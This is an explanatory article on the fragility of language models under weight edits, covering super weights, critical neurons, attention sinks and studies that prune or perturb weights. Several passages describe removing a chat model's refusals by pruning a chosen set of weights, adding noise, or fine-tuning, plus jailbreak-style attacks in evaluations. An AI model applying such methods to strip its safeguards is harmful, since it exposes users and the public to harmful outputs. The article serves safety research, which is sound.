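# Are a language model's capabilities harder to break than its safety behavior when its weights are changed?

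## What does it mean for a behavior to be fragile in the weights?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Models have from under a billion to many trillions of weights (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can change them. Engineers round them to save memory, companies train them further on their own data, and researchers delete some or add random noise to see what happens. A change can break some of the model's behaviors while leaving others intact.

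Changing a model's weights can make either its capabilities or its safety behavior look fragile. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted a single weight from a model with about seven billion, and the model then produced gibberish. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) deleted a carefully chosen set of under 3% of a chat model's weights, after which it answered most harmful requests and kept much of its general ability. Is safety more fragile than capability when both are tested in the same way? If so, would that show a capability-alignment gap, meaning that a model's abilities hold up or generalize better than its alignment does?

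### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the running vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on one position at a time. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

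x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The equations leave out a rescaling step. Every layer receives the sum of all earlier contributions, so a very large number that enters the stream early stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

The weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Inside the MLP, a first matrix expands the stream's vector into a longer list of activations, one for each neuron, and a second matrix, the down-projection, shrinks that list back to the stream's width. (Many recent models have an extra "gate" matrix at the first step.) *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) writes the MLP's output as a sum over neurons of each neuron's activation times its column of the down-projection. A single down-projection weight therefore links one neuron to one dimension of the stream, and it contributes the activation times the weight to that dimension. In Llama-2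 7B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these papers, each layer's down-projection is a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, with about 45 million weights. Wei and colleagues, however, use "neuron" for a single entry in such a matrix, so their counts of neurons are counts of weights.

Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text; Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1. In post-training, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers first tune the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses, then train it to prefer some answers over others, then reward it for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Refusals come mostly from the first two steps, where the training data includes examples of declining requests such as how to embezzle money. Post-training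 uses much less data than pretraining, which is one reason to expect refusals to break more easily than capabilities. But post-training also improves mathematics and coding, so refusals are better compared with those skills than with general knowledge of English.

### How researchers score skills and refusals

The simplest measure of capability is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the intact Llama-7B scored 7.08 on a standard sample of web text. Multiple-choice tests are the next simplest measure. The best known, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so a model that guesses blindly gets about a quarter of them right. Other tests, such as the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, require the model to write out its answer, so a guess is almost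 never right.

Damage to a model's weights can look sudden or gradual depending on the test. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of noise to models and graded the answers they generated. Scores stayed flat at first and then collapsed. On benchmarks based on the probabilities that a model assigns to text, the decline was smooth. Part of the explanation is that the right token can lose a good deal of probability and still be the most likely one. Chen and colleagues think this isn't the full explanation, because the wording of answers often changed inside the flat region while the final answer stayed correct. If a comparison grades skills by probability and refusals by generated text, any difference it finds may therefore come from the tests.

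Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues took 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful if the response lacked the stock phrases of a refusal. They ran the test under normal use and under two kinds of attack, one that appends optimized strings to the request and one that changes how the model picks its tokens.

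Phrase matching can count gibberish as a successful attack. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) prints some responses of Llama-2 7B chat at different levels of noise. At moderate noise, the model wrote a fluent guide to spreading computer viruses. At the highest level, it produced strings of disconnected words, which would be no use to an attacker but count as a successful attack because they contain no refusal. Phrase matching can also make the opposite error. The pretrained Llama-2, which had no refusal training, sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the phrase matcher counted that as refusal. Peng and colleagues repeated the noise test with a separate model as the judge and found a similar pattern, so the scoring method doesn't explain their result. But an attack success rate means little without some check that the model can still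 write coherently.

Refusal is also a narrow measure of alignment. Peng and colleagues describe aligned models as trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and refusal concerns only harmlessness. A model could refuse every request in AdvBench and still deceive its users about everything else, or it could lose its refusals and remain honest. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks may not cover every definition of safety, and the same is true of almost every experiment of this kind.

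### Three meanings of "fragile"

People who call a behavior fragile may have any of three properties in mind.

Concentration is how few weights someone has to delete to destroy a behavior. If deleting one weight ruins all of a model's output, including its refusals, then safety and capability are equally concentrated, and concentration alone can't show which is more fragile.

Separability is how far someone can destroy one behavior while the others survive. Definitions of "safety-critical" weights differ in whether they account for it. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks a weight by how much changing it would alter the expected safety of the model's responses, so a weight that every behavior needs can rank very high. Wei and colleagues instead scored each weight separately on refusals and on ordinary instructions, and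 kept those that ranked high for refusals but not near the top for ordinary instructions. When they removed weights without this exclusion, general ability collapsed along with the refusals.

Basin width is how far the weights can move, in a typical direction, before the behavior changes. The metaphor is a valley with a flat floor and steep sides. *AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as the region around a model's weights where the attack success rate stays below a set threshold. Chen and colleagues define basins for any benchmark. In their definition, a model has a basin of size σ if adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight lowers its expected score by at most a small tolerance.

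A model with ten weights is enough to show how the three differ. Let w1 equal 4, w2 and w3 equal 1 each, and the other seven equal 2 each. The strength of a skill is w1 + w2 + w3, which is 6. The strength of refusal is w1 plus the seven weights that equal 2, which is 18. Each behavior fails when its strength drops below half its starting value.

In terms of concentration, the skill is more fragile than refusal. Deleting w1 alone breaks the skill, leaving it with a strength of 2, while refusal survives with 14. Breaking refusal takes at least four deletions, such as w1 and three of the weights that contribute 2 each, which leaves it with a strength of 8.

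Separability reverses the order. The skill fails only if w1 is deleted, which also removes at least 4 of refusal's 18 points. Refusal can be broken without affecting the skill. Deleting five of the 2s reduces refusal's strength to 8 and leaves the skill with all 6 of its points. This takes one more deletion than the smallest set that breaks refusal, but that smaller set includes w1 and so breaks the skill too.

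If we now add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to all ten weights, the skill's strength, which is the sum of three weights, varies with a standard deviation of √3 × σ. The skill breaks if its strength falls by more than 3 points. Refusal's strength is the sum of eight weights, so it varies more, with a standard deviation of √8 × σ, but it has to fall by more than 9 points before refusal breaks. At σ = 1.7, the noise breaks the skill about one time in six and refusal about one time in thirty.

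| | Skill | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest deletions that break it | 1 | 4 |
| Most of the other behavior that can survive | 78% | 100% |
| Noise per weight that breaks it one time in six | 1.7 | 3.2 |

### Ways to change the weights, and what can be matched

Deleting a weight means setting it to zero. Researchers usually choose which weights to delete using an importance score. One score that Wei and colleagues use multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight. The result estimates how much the error would change if the weight were deleted. Deleting the same number of weights at random gives a baseline.

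To set the scale of random noise, Peng and colleagues draw a random direction, rescale it in each layer to the length of that layer's weight vector, and move the weights a fraction α of the way along it. At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer is a tenth as long as that layer's weight vector.

Compression isn't meant to harm a model, but it changes nearly all the weights at once. The most common form, quantization, rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. In the simple version that Yu and colleagues describe, the spacing of the grid is (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^(N−1) − 1), where N is the number of bits. With four bits and weights between −1 and 1, the spacing is about 0.29 and no weight moves by more than 0.15. If the same block also contains a single weight of 10, the spacing grows to about 1.57. Every other weight is then rounded to either −1 or 0.57, which removes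 most of the information in those weights.

A worst-case change is the most damaging one of a given size, and researchers look for it by following gradients. In the toy model, lowering w1, w2 and w3 by 1 each brings the skill to the edge of failure, and that change has a length of √3, or about 1.7. Noise that breaks the skill one time in six has a typical size of √3 on each of the ten weights, so its total length is typically about 5.5, or √10 times that of the worst-case change. In a model with seven billion weights, the same arithmetic gives a ratio of around 84,000. Real networks aren't simple sums, so the number is only an illustration, but it shows why a model can withstand a lot of noise and still be ruined by a tiny change in a particular direction.

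Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and the data determines the direction in which the weights change. It can be used to remove refusals deliberately, but it can also weaken them by accident when the goal is only to teach the model a new task. Chen and colleagues expect the effects of fine-tuning to fall between those of noise and those of a worst-case change to the weights.

These methods define equal changes to the weights differently. Yu and colleagues match changes loosely by the number of weights deleted, comparing the damage from deleting one weight with the damage from deleting 7,000 other very large ones. Chen and colleagues match changes by norm, the overall length of the change. They rescale their noise, worst-case and fine-tuning directions to the same length, which makes the directions comparable but removes information about how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights.

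A fair comparison also has to match the aim of the search, which is harder to do and probably matters more. Wei and colleagues tried many combinations of cutoffs to find weights whose removal damages refusals but spares everything else. A comparable test of arithmetic, for example, would require an equally thorough search for weights whose removal damages arithmetic but spares everything else, including refusals. Without such a test, refusals may seem easier to remove cleanly only because researchers looked for a way to do it.

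Scores need a common scale as well, because many capability tests award points for guessing. Above-chance retention corrects for this:

retention = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

Wei and colleagues measure general ability as the average accuracy on six tests, three with two options per question and three with four, so blind guessing scores about 0.375. Llama-2 7B chat starts at 0.58, and in some of their experiments they treat any average above 0.5 as reasonable. A model that falls from 0.58 to 0.50 has kept (0.50 − 0.375) / (0.58 − 0.375), or 61%, of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 86% of its raw accuracy. The chance level for refusals is close to zero, since a model producing gibberish refuses nothing, so dividing the new refusal rate by the original one is adequate.

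## Why can removing one weight destroy a language model?

Researchers found the super weight while looking for the source of some very large values inside transformers. According to Yu and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) noticed a few oversized weights that appear early in pretraining, and found that disabling them substantially harmed the model. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) then described outlier features, which are a few dimensions of a language model's internal state that hold far larger values than the rest once the model is large enough. Those values are a small share of the total, but a compressed model works well only if compression preserves them.

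Sun and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme case, massive activations, which are single values rather than whole dimensions. They appear at the same few positions whatever the text and stay about the same size through most of the layers. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, reported that they can be up to 100,000 times as large as other activations. Sun and colleagues thought these values work as constants, like the bias term in a linear equation, but didn't explain where they come from. Yu and colleagues traced them to individual weights.

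### How a single prompt locates the weight

The search relies on the arithmetic of the down-projection, whose output is a sum over neurons:

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik × W_jk

Here X_ik is the activation of neuron k at position i in the text, W_jk is the weight that links neuron k to dimension j of the residual stream, and Y_ij is the amount that the MLP block adds to dimension j at that position. In Llama-7B the sum runs over 11,008 neurons. If one neuron's activation and its weight are both far larger than the others, a single product dominates the sum:

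Y_ij ≈ X_ik × W_jk

One neuron can contribute far more to an output than all the others combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all but one of the neurons have activations of around 0.1 and weights of around 0.02, with random signs. Each contributes about 0.002 in magnitude, and because these contributions partly cancel, their sum is typically about 0.2. If the last neuron has an activation of 300 and a weight of 2, it contributes 600. An enormous output therefore points to one enormous input and the weight that connects them.

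To find that weight, Yu and colleagues run one prompt through the model and record the largest input and output of every down-projection. The input spike's index gives the weight's column, and the output spike's index gives its row. In Llama-7B both spikes occur in layer 2 (counting from 0), and the super weight is at row 3968, column 7003. When they set it to zero, the massive activation shrank by 75%, so this weight produces most of it. They then repeat the search on the damaged model until the spikes have mostly gone. The procedure needs no training data or gradients.

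*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) explains that the published code flags a weight as a candidate when the input and output of the same down-projection both spike above 50. The researcher must then delete the weight to see whether the model breaks. Wesel also found that some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but disappeared when he averaged over 100 varied prompts.

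Yu and colleagues published the coordinates of the super weights in a range of open models. Most of the models have three or fewer, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini has six. All are in down-projections, usually in an early layer, though OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has one as late as layer 24 of 32. The three super weights in Llama-30B are all in row 5633, and the four in OLMo-7B are all in row 269. Weights in the same row feed the same dimension of the stream, so these models seem to build up one very large value in several steps.

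One weight among billions can matter so much largely because it produces a number far larger than those around it, near the start of the network. In Llama-7B, that number stays the same size through nearly thirty later layers, all of which were trained with it present. Deleting the weight therefore changes the input to every one of those layers.

### What one deletion does to Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues tested Llama-7B on seven tasks. Six are multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense. The seventh, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage, so a guess is almost never right. They compared the intact model with a copy missing the super weight, and with a copy that kept the super weight but lost 7,000 of the other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight. The retention figures below are calculated from their scores after the correction for guessing.

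| Test | Chance score | Intact | Without the super weight | Above-chance retention | Retention without 7,000 other large weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 41.81 | 19.80 | none (below chance) | 98% |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 75.29 | 39.60 | 29% | 99% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 56.93 | 30.68 | 18% | 98% |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 73.51 | 0.52 | 1% | 95% |
| PIQA | 50 | 78.67 | 59.90 | 35% | 99% |
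| SciQ | 25 | 94.60 | 39.40 | 21% | 100% |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 70.01 | 56.12 | 31% | 96% |
| Average | 28.6 | 70.11 | 35.14 | 16% | 98% |

Removing one weight, the super weight, cut the average score from 70.11 to 35.14, while removing the 7,000 others left it at 69.22. After correcting for guessing, about a sixth of the model's ability survived the loss of the super weight. The uncorrected scores would suggest that half did.

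Even that sixth probably overstates what the model can still do. Multiple-choice tests of this kind compare the probabilities of a few fixed options, and the right one can still be the most probable when the model would never write any of them. Wesel saw a newer model score above chance on MMLU while its chat replies were nonsense. On LAMBADA, which has no answer options, Llama-7B kept under 1% of its score.

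Deleting the one weight also raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.67 to 1,211, while deleting the 7,000 raised it only to 6.08. The first increase is a factor of about 214, somewhat less than the three orders of magnitude in the abstract of Yu and colleagues.

However, Yu and colleagues chose the 7,000 weights by size alone, so the result shows only that the super weight is exceptional among large weights. Removing a different 7,000, chosen for the damage their removal causes, might harm the model much more.

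Instruction tuning leaves the super weight in the same place. Yu and colleagues found it at the same coordinates in Llama-2 7B and its chat version, and likewise in Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Su and colleagues found two super weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images and has a language component descended from Llama-2 7B. One of them, at row 2533 and column 7890 of layer 1, is the super weight that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2 7B. Evidently, pretraining creates these weights and later training builds on them. Refusals come from post-training, so a chat model's refusals depend on the same super weights as its skills, and deleting the super weight of Llama-2 7B chat should remove both.

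### Models that fail only when several units go together

Other models seem to have no single point of failure, but a small group of units whose joint loss is fatal. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters for what they call critical neurons. Their search has two stages. First, they take a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, add random noise to the model's internal representation of it 100 times, and score each unit by how much its activation changes on average:

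importance(s) = average over noisy runs of |clean activation of s − noisy activation of s|

They then mask units by setting their activations to zero. They mask the most important unit first, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

The search ended after between 3 and 45 units. Five or fewer were enough for 12 of the 21 models, and three were enough for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the set. Most of the critical units are in down-projections, near the beginning or the end of the network. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, masking the critical units brought the scores on seven benchmarks to exactly zero, even on a coding test that gave credit for any answer containing something recognizable as code.

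Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of the four critical units in each of two small Llama models, and both models collapsed only when all four were masked. Llama-3.2-1B starts with a perplexity of 17.9, which stays below 18.5 with any one unit masked and below 25 with any three masked. Masking all four raises it to about 1.6 million. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the worst combination of three raises perplexity from 13.5 to 30, and masking all four raises it to about 387,000. Leaving any one of the units intact apparently prevents the collapse, unlike in Llama-7B, where removing a single weight is enough to cause it.

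In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations of the seven critical units raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but cutting them to 30% of their original size raised it to about 2,200. Setting them to zero raised perplexity to 3.9 million, while reversing their signs raised it only to 26. The size of these activations seems to matter more than their sign.

The abstract describes the complete collapse of a 72-billion-parameter model, "with perplexity increasing by up to 20 orders of magnitude", but that figure is for Gemma-7B, a much smaller model from Google. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B increases by about three orders of magnitude, from 10 to 22,400. Beyond a certain point, further increases also mean little. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 128,000. A higher perplexity means that the model gives too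 much probability to wrong tokens, but its text is no less useful than random text.

The damage to Qwen2.5-32B can hardly be called a collapse. Masking its 45 units raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101, just past the tenfold threshold. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold increase, even masking the top 1,000 units didn't reach it.

It is also hard to reconstruct how Qin and colleagues count units. They mask activations, so each unit they remove silences thousands of weights. In Llama-3-8B, one input to a down-projection feeds 4,096 weights, and one output sums the products of 14,336. Their results therefore can't be compared with a count of single weights. They give the model's five critical units as 2.21 in every 100 million, which implies about 226 million neurons, but its MLP blocks contain only 32 × 14,336, or about 459,000. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues,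 2026) uses a broader definition that includes the attention blocks, and counts 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Qin and colleagues call the same rate a share of total parameters, but the model has about 8 billion parameters, so 226 million doesn't match that total either. The claim that three units in over 1.1 billion can disable a model is therefore best read as a claim about the number of units removed, not their share of the model.

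Ji and colleagues used a different search and reached a similar result in newer models. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a multilingual task, and selected the units that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four. Then they masked a growing share of these units until the model broke. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking 90 of them brought the scores on all four kinds of task to zero, while masking 90 random units had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, masking 126 brought the scores to zero. The choice of test again mattered, because Qwen3-8B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 15.7 to 23.7 while its benchmark scores fell to zero.

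These counts are upper bounds on how many units must be removed to break a model. A search that masks units in ranked order can show that a set is large enough, but the set may include units that had little to do with the failure. The count also depends heavily on the ranking. When Qin and colleagues ranked units by the size of their activations or gradients, masking 1,000 of them did only modest damage to models that their own method broke with three to seven. Counts also vary between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core in Vision-Language Models* reports that removing four neurons is enough to break LLaVA-1.5-7B, while InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B takes a few thousand, even though both contain language models descended from Llama. InstructBLIP may be harder to break, or the search may have missed a smaller set.

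### Why the largest weights are the wrong place to look

In July 2026, a replication cast doubt on how general super weights are. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) mainly tests whether super weights can be trained on their own, but it starts by deleting them from ten models.

For five of the ten models, Subramanian and colleagues deleted weights at coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, and all five models collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951 after two deletions. After one deletion, Mistral-7B's perplexity was too large for the computer to represent, and its ARC-Easy score fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is chance. OLMo-7B was a partial exception, because its perplexity rose to 42,024 but its ARC-Easy score fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so it kept about 73% of its above-chance accuracy. Subramanian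 and colleagues attribute this to the model's larger capacity. Another possible reason is that they deleted two weights from OLMo-7B, whereas Yu and colleagues list four.

Subramanian and colleagues had no published coordinates for the other five models, so they deleted the two largest weights in the down-projections. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity stayed at 11.96 and accuracy on ARC-Easy stayed at 66.3%. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it were also unaffected. They conclude in the abstract that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

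The experiment shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, not that these five models lack them. This is expected from the equation for the down-projection, where a weight's contribution also depends on the activation of its neuron. In the invented example, a weight of 3 on a neuron with an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 2 on a neuron with an activation of 300 contributes 600. Likewise, the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and deleting them is harmless. Yu and colleagues had already deleted 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B with little effect, so the five null results look much like that control experiment repeated in new models.

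Su and colleagues' findings settle the question for at least one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B. They searched it for activation spikes and found four super weights, all in layer 1. Deleting them made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. The evidence is sample outputs rather than benchmark scores, but the contrast with the unchanged perplexity is clear. All four weights are in column 1417, so they carry a single neuron's signal to four dimensions of the residual stream. Qin and colleagues also found four critical units in the instruction-tuned version of this model. The two groups may have found the same structure by different methods, but matching counts don't prove it, and the counts for Phi-3-mini differ.

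Three of the remaining models have known weak points. Qin and colleagues broke Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by masking 11 units and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B by masking four, and Ji and colleagues broke Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking 90. These results involve units rather than single weights, so these models may have no single weight whose removal would break them. It is still unknown whether Gemma-2-9B has a weak point of either kind.

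Subramanian and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the spikes are a stable property of a model. They ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so for every passage, while the next most consistent did so for only 63%. But Yu and colleagues list just two super weights for OLMo-1B, and deleting those two is enough to wreck the model, so a weight can produce a large spike every time without being essential.

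### Do newer models have super weights?

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one larger MLP, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts across its 48 layers and uses about a tenth of its weights for each token. Because no expert processes all of the text, this design might make the model less dependent on any one of them.

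Su and colleagues found that a few experts in mixture-of-experts models produce far larger outputs than the rest, and called them super experts. To count as one, an expert's largest output had to be in the top 0.5% across the model, be at least a tenth of the overall maximum, and come from a layer where massive activations form. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3, with peak outputs of 744, 540 and 430. The next highest peak was 63.5. They found one super expert in Mixtral-8x7B, two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ten in DeepSeek-R1.

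Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its average on nine standard tests from 70.2 to 55.0, and its score on school arithmetic from 89.6 to 42.4. Removing three experts at random made no difference. The damage was far greater when the model had to reason at length before answering. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems then fell from 88% to 1.4%, and in the transcripts it repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. DeepSeek-R1 without its ten super experts could still predict ordinary text fairly well, as its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. But it could no longer finish a chain of reasoning, and its average on five reasoning and coding tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8.

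The same super experts appear in four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, including the base model and those Alibaba trained to follow instructions or to reason. Llama-2's super weights are similarly consistent across versions, but super experts are much larger. Wesel estimates that three experts make up about 0.046% of the model's weights, or about 14 million.

Su and colleagues traced the spikes inside the three super experts to one weight in each, all in row 940, and found that deleting those three weights was enough to make the model's output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel, who works at Ceramic AI, independently got the same result. He adapted the code of Yu and colleagues to record every expert separately and found critical weights in the same three experts. His samples of gibberish exaggerate the effect a little because he set the model to choose its words with unusually high randomness.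 At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately.

Wesel ran the same search on three other mixture-of-experts models. All three had activation spikes, and therefore candidate super weights, but they still wrote coherent text after he deleted the candidates, and their MMLU scores hardly changed. He thinks this is because developers train routers to share work evenly among experts, which makes it harder for any one weight to become indispensable. The developers of Qwen3 enforced that balance more loosely, over large batches of text rather than small ones, so its experts could specialize more. Wesel didn't test this explanation because he would have had to train large models from scratch. He also notes that some spikes survived the deletions, which suggests that they originate outside the down-projections, the only place the search looks.

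The evidence on newer models is mixed. Qwen3-30B-A3B has super weights, but the usual search finds none in three other mixture-of-experts models. All of these models have public weights and date from 2025 or earlier. Only the companies that own closed models can run the test on them. Developers may be able to design the weakness out. Su and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Alibaba's Qwen team added a small gate to the output of each attention head. This improved the models slightly and eliminated the extreme activations, and a model without extreme activations would not need a weight that creates them.

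## Do super weights store a model's capabilities?

Deleting a super weight could destroy a model's abilities in two ways. The weight might store some of those abilities, so that deleting it erases them. Or it might support a computation that every output needs, so the abilities remain in the other weights but the model can't use them. A single weight can't store an ability by itself, because it usually takes up 16 bits, enough for two letters of text. But it could still be a vital part of a larger store of knowledge, and ruling that out requires evidence about what the weight does.

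### From one weight to an attention sink

The super weight has most of its effect on the first token of a text. Each token in a transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the early attention blocks therefore transform this token in the same way in every text and push its vector toward one particular direction. (This is a different Sun from the one whose group described massive activations in 2024.) When they tried every item in the vocabularies of seven models as the first token, more than 98% produced massive activations there, though they rarely did so later in a text.

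An early MLP then amplifies the vector. In models with a gate matrix, the MLP computes two numbers from the same input and multiplies them. If both respond to the same direction, their product grows with the square of the input's size. The down-projection, which contains the super weight, enlarges the result again. In Llama-2 7B, Sun and colleagues located the jump in size in the second layer's MLP, where Yu and colleagues had found that model's super weight.

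Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute this account's assumption that the gate's activation function passes its input through almost unchanged. They found this to be roughly true in only one of six models. They trace the spike to a single dimension of the MLP's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this is dimension 894, which has a value of about 8.8 for the first token in their example, while every other dimension is below 2. When they fed the MLP random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in dimension 894, but not if it was in either of two other dimensions. Almost all of the output then comes from column 1417 of the down-projection. Random numbers have no meaning, so the spike doesn't depend on what a text is about.

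The massive activation then stays in the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that later blocks typically add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same dimensions, until a block near the end adds a similar value with the opposite sign and cancels it. In between, every block rescales the stream before using it:

rescaled x = √d × x / (length of x)

Here d is the number of dimensions. In an invented example, a vector has 4,096 dimensions, one with a value of 1,000 and the rest with values of about 1. Its length is about 1,002, so rescaling turns the 1,000 into about 64 and each 1 into about 0.06. Without the spike, the 1s would have stayed at about 1. The spike therefore shrinks most of what made this token different from any other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B hardly varied across inputs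 from several tasks once the spike had formed.

Attention heads use this nearly constant vector. Each attention block contains many heads, and each head scores every earlier position by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from the earlier one. The head turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the positions' "value" vectors. In many heads, the first token gets the highest score almost regardless of the query, a pattern called an attention sink. In a 15-billion-parameter model trained for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

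### Why a head needs somewhere to put unused attention

A head turns scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight on position j = exp(score of j) / Σ_k exp(score of k)

A head's attention weights are all positive and sum to one, so it can't give zero attention to every token. Suppose a head can attend to 100 earlier tokens, none of them relevant. If their scores are equal, each gets 1% of the attention, and the head adds an average of all 100 to the stream. If the first token's score is 10 points higher than the others, it becomes a sink that gets 99.6% of the attention. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), the sink's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends only to the sink adds almost nothing.

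Real heads behave this way. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces two examples from earlier work. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama-2 7B, is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

Ran-Milo also proved that some tasks make a sink unavoidable. In his task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. As the error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, the attention it gives the first token at every non-trigger position must approach 100%. If a head kept giving some of its attention to ordinary tokens, it could output zero only by shrinking their value vectors to almost nothing, and then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees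 only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Attention whose weights need not sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

If sinks are off switches, deleting a super weight should leave many heads adding noise to the stream. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this explanation in one model but shows that it is incomplete. The experiment held the three dimensions with the largest activations at zero or at a typical value throughout each of three models. In Llama-3-8B, attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, and perplexity rose from about 25 to over a million. In two older designs, the sinks remained, but perplexity still rose from about 45 to 4,000 in GPT-2 and from about 30 to 10,000 in Pythia-410M. Doing the same to three random dimensions raised perplexity by at most about 20%.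 Massive activations evidently do something in those two older models besides creating sinks, although the test used only eight passages and was a harsher change than deleting one weight.

### Putting the massive activation back

Yu and colleagues tested how much of the damage in Llama-7B comes from losing the massive activation. Deleting the super weight lowered average accuracy on their seven tests from 70.11 to 35.14. Restoring the activation by hand at the layer where it first appears raised accuracy to 49.94, recovering about 42% of the loss.

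That figure is probably too generous. The paper's table gives a slightly different average, 50.09, and shows the restored model's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande matching the original model's to two decimal places. Because the restored model is otherwise badly damaged, these matches look more like a copying error than a full recovery. On the other five tests, it recovers about 31% of the lost accuracy. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply a missing word, it recovers only 17%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text falls from 1,211 to 721, compared with 5.67 in the intact model. On a logarithmic scale, which is how training measures error, this undoes about a tenth of the damage.

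Most of the harm therefore has another cause. The super weight acts at every token position, so deleting it also changes the same dimension of the residual stream at positions without the massive activation. Yu and colleagues mention this effect but don't measure it separately.

Even a partial recovery is evidence that the weight doesn't store knowledge. The massive activation is nearly the same for every text, so it can't contain the answers to science questions. But restoring it raised the model's score on SciQ, a science test, from 39.4 to 61.7, so the knowledge behind those extra correct answers must have been in the other weights. OLMo-7B is further evidence, since it kept most of its accuracy on another science test after losing two super weights.

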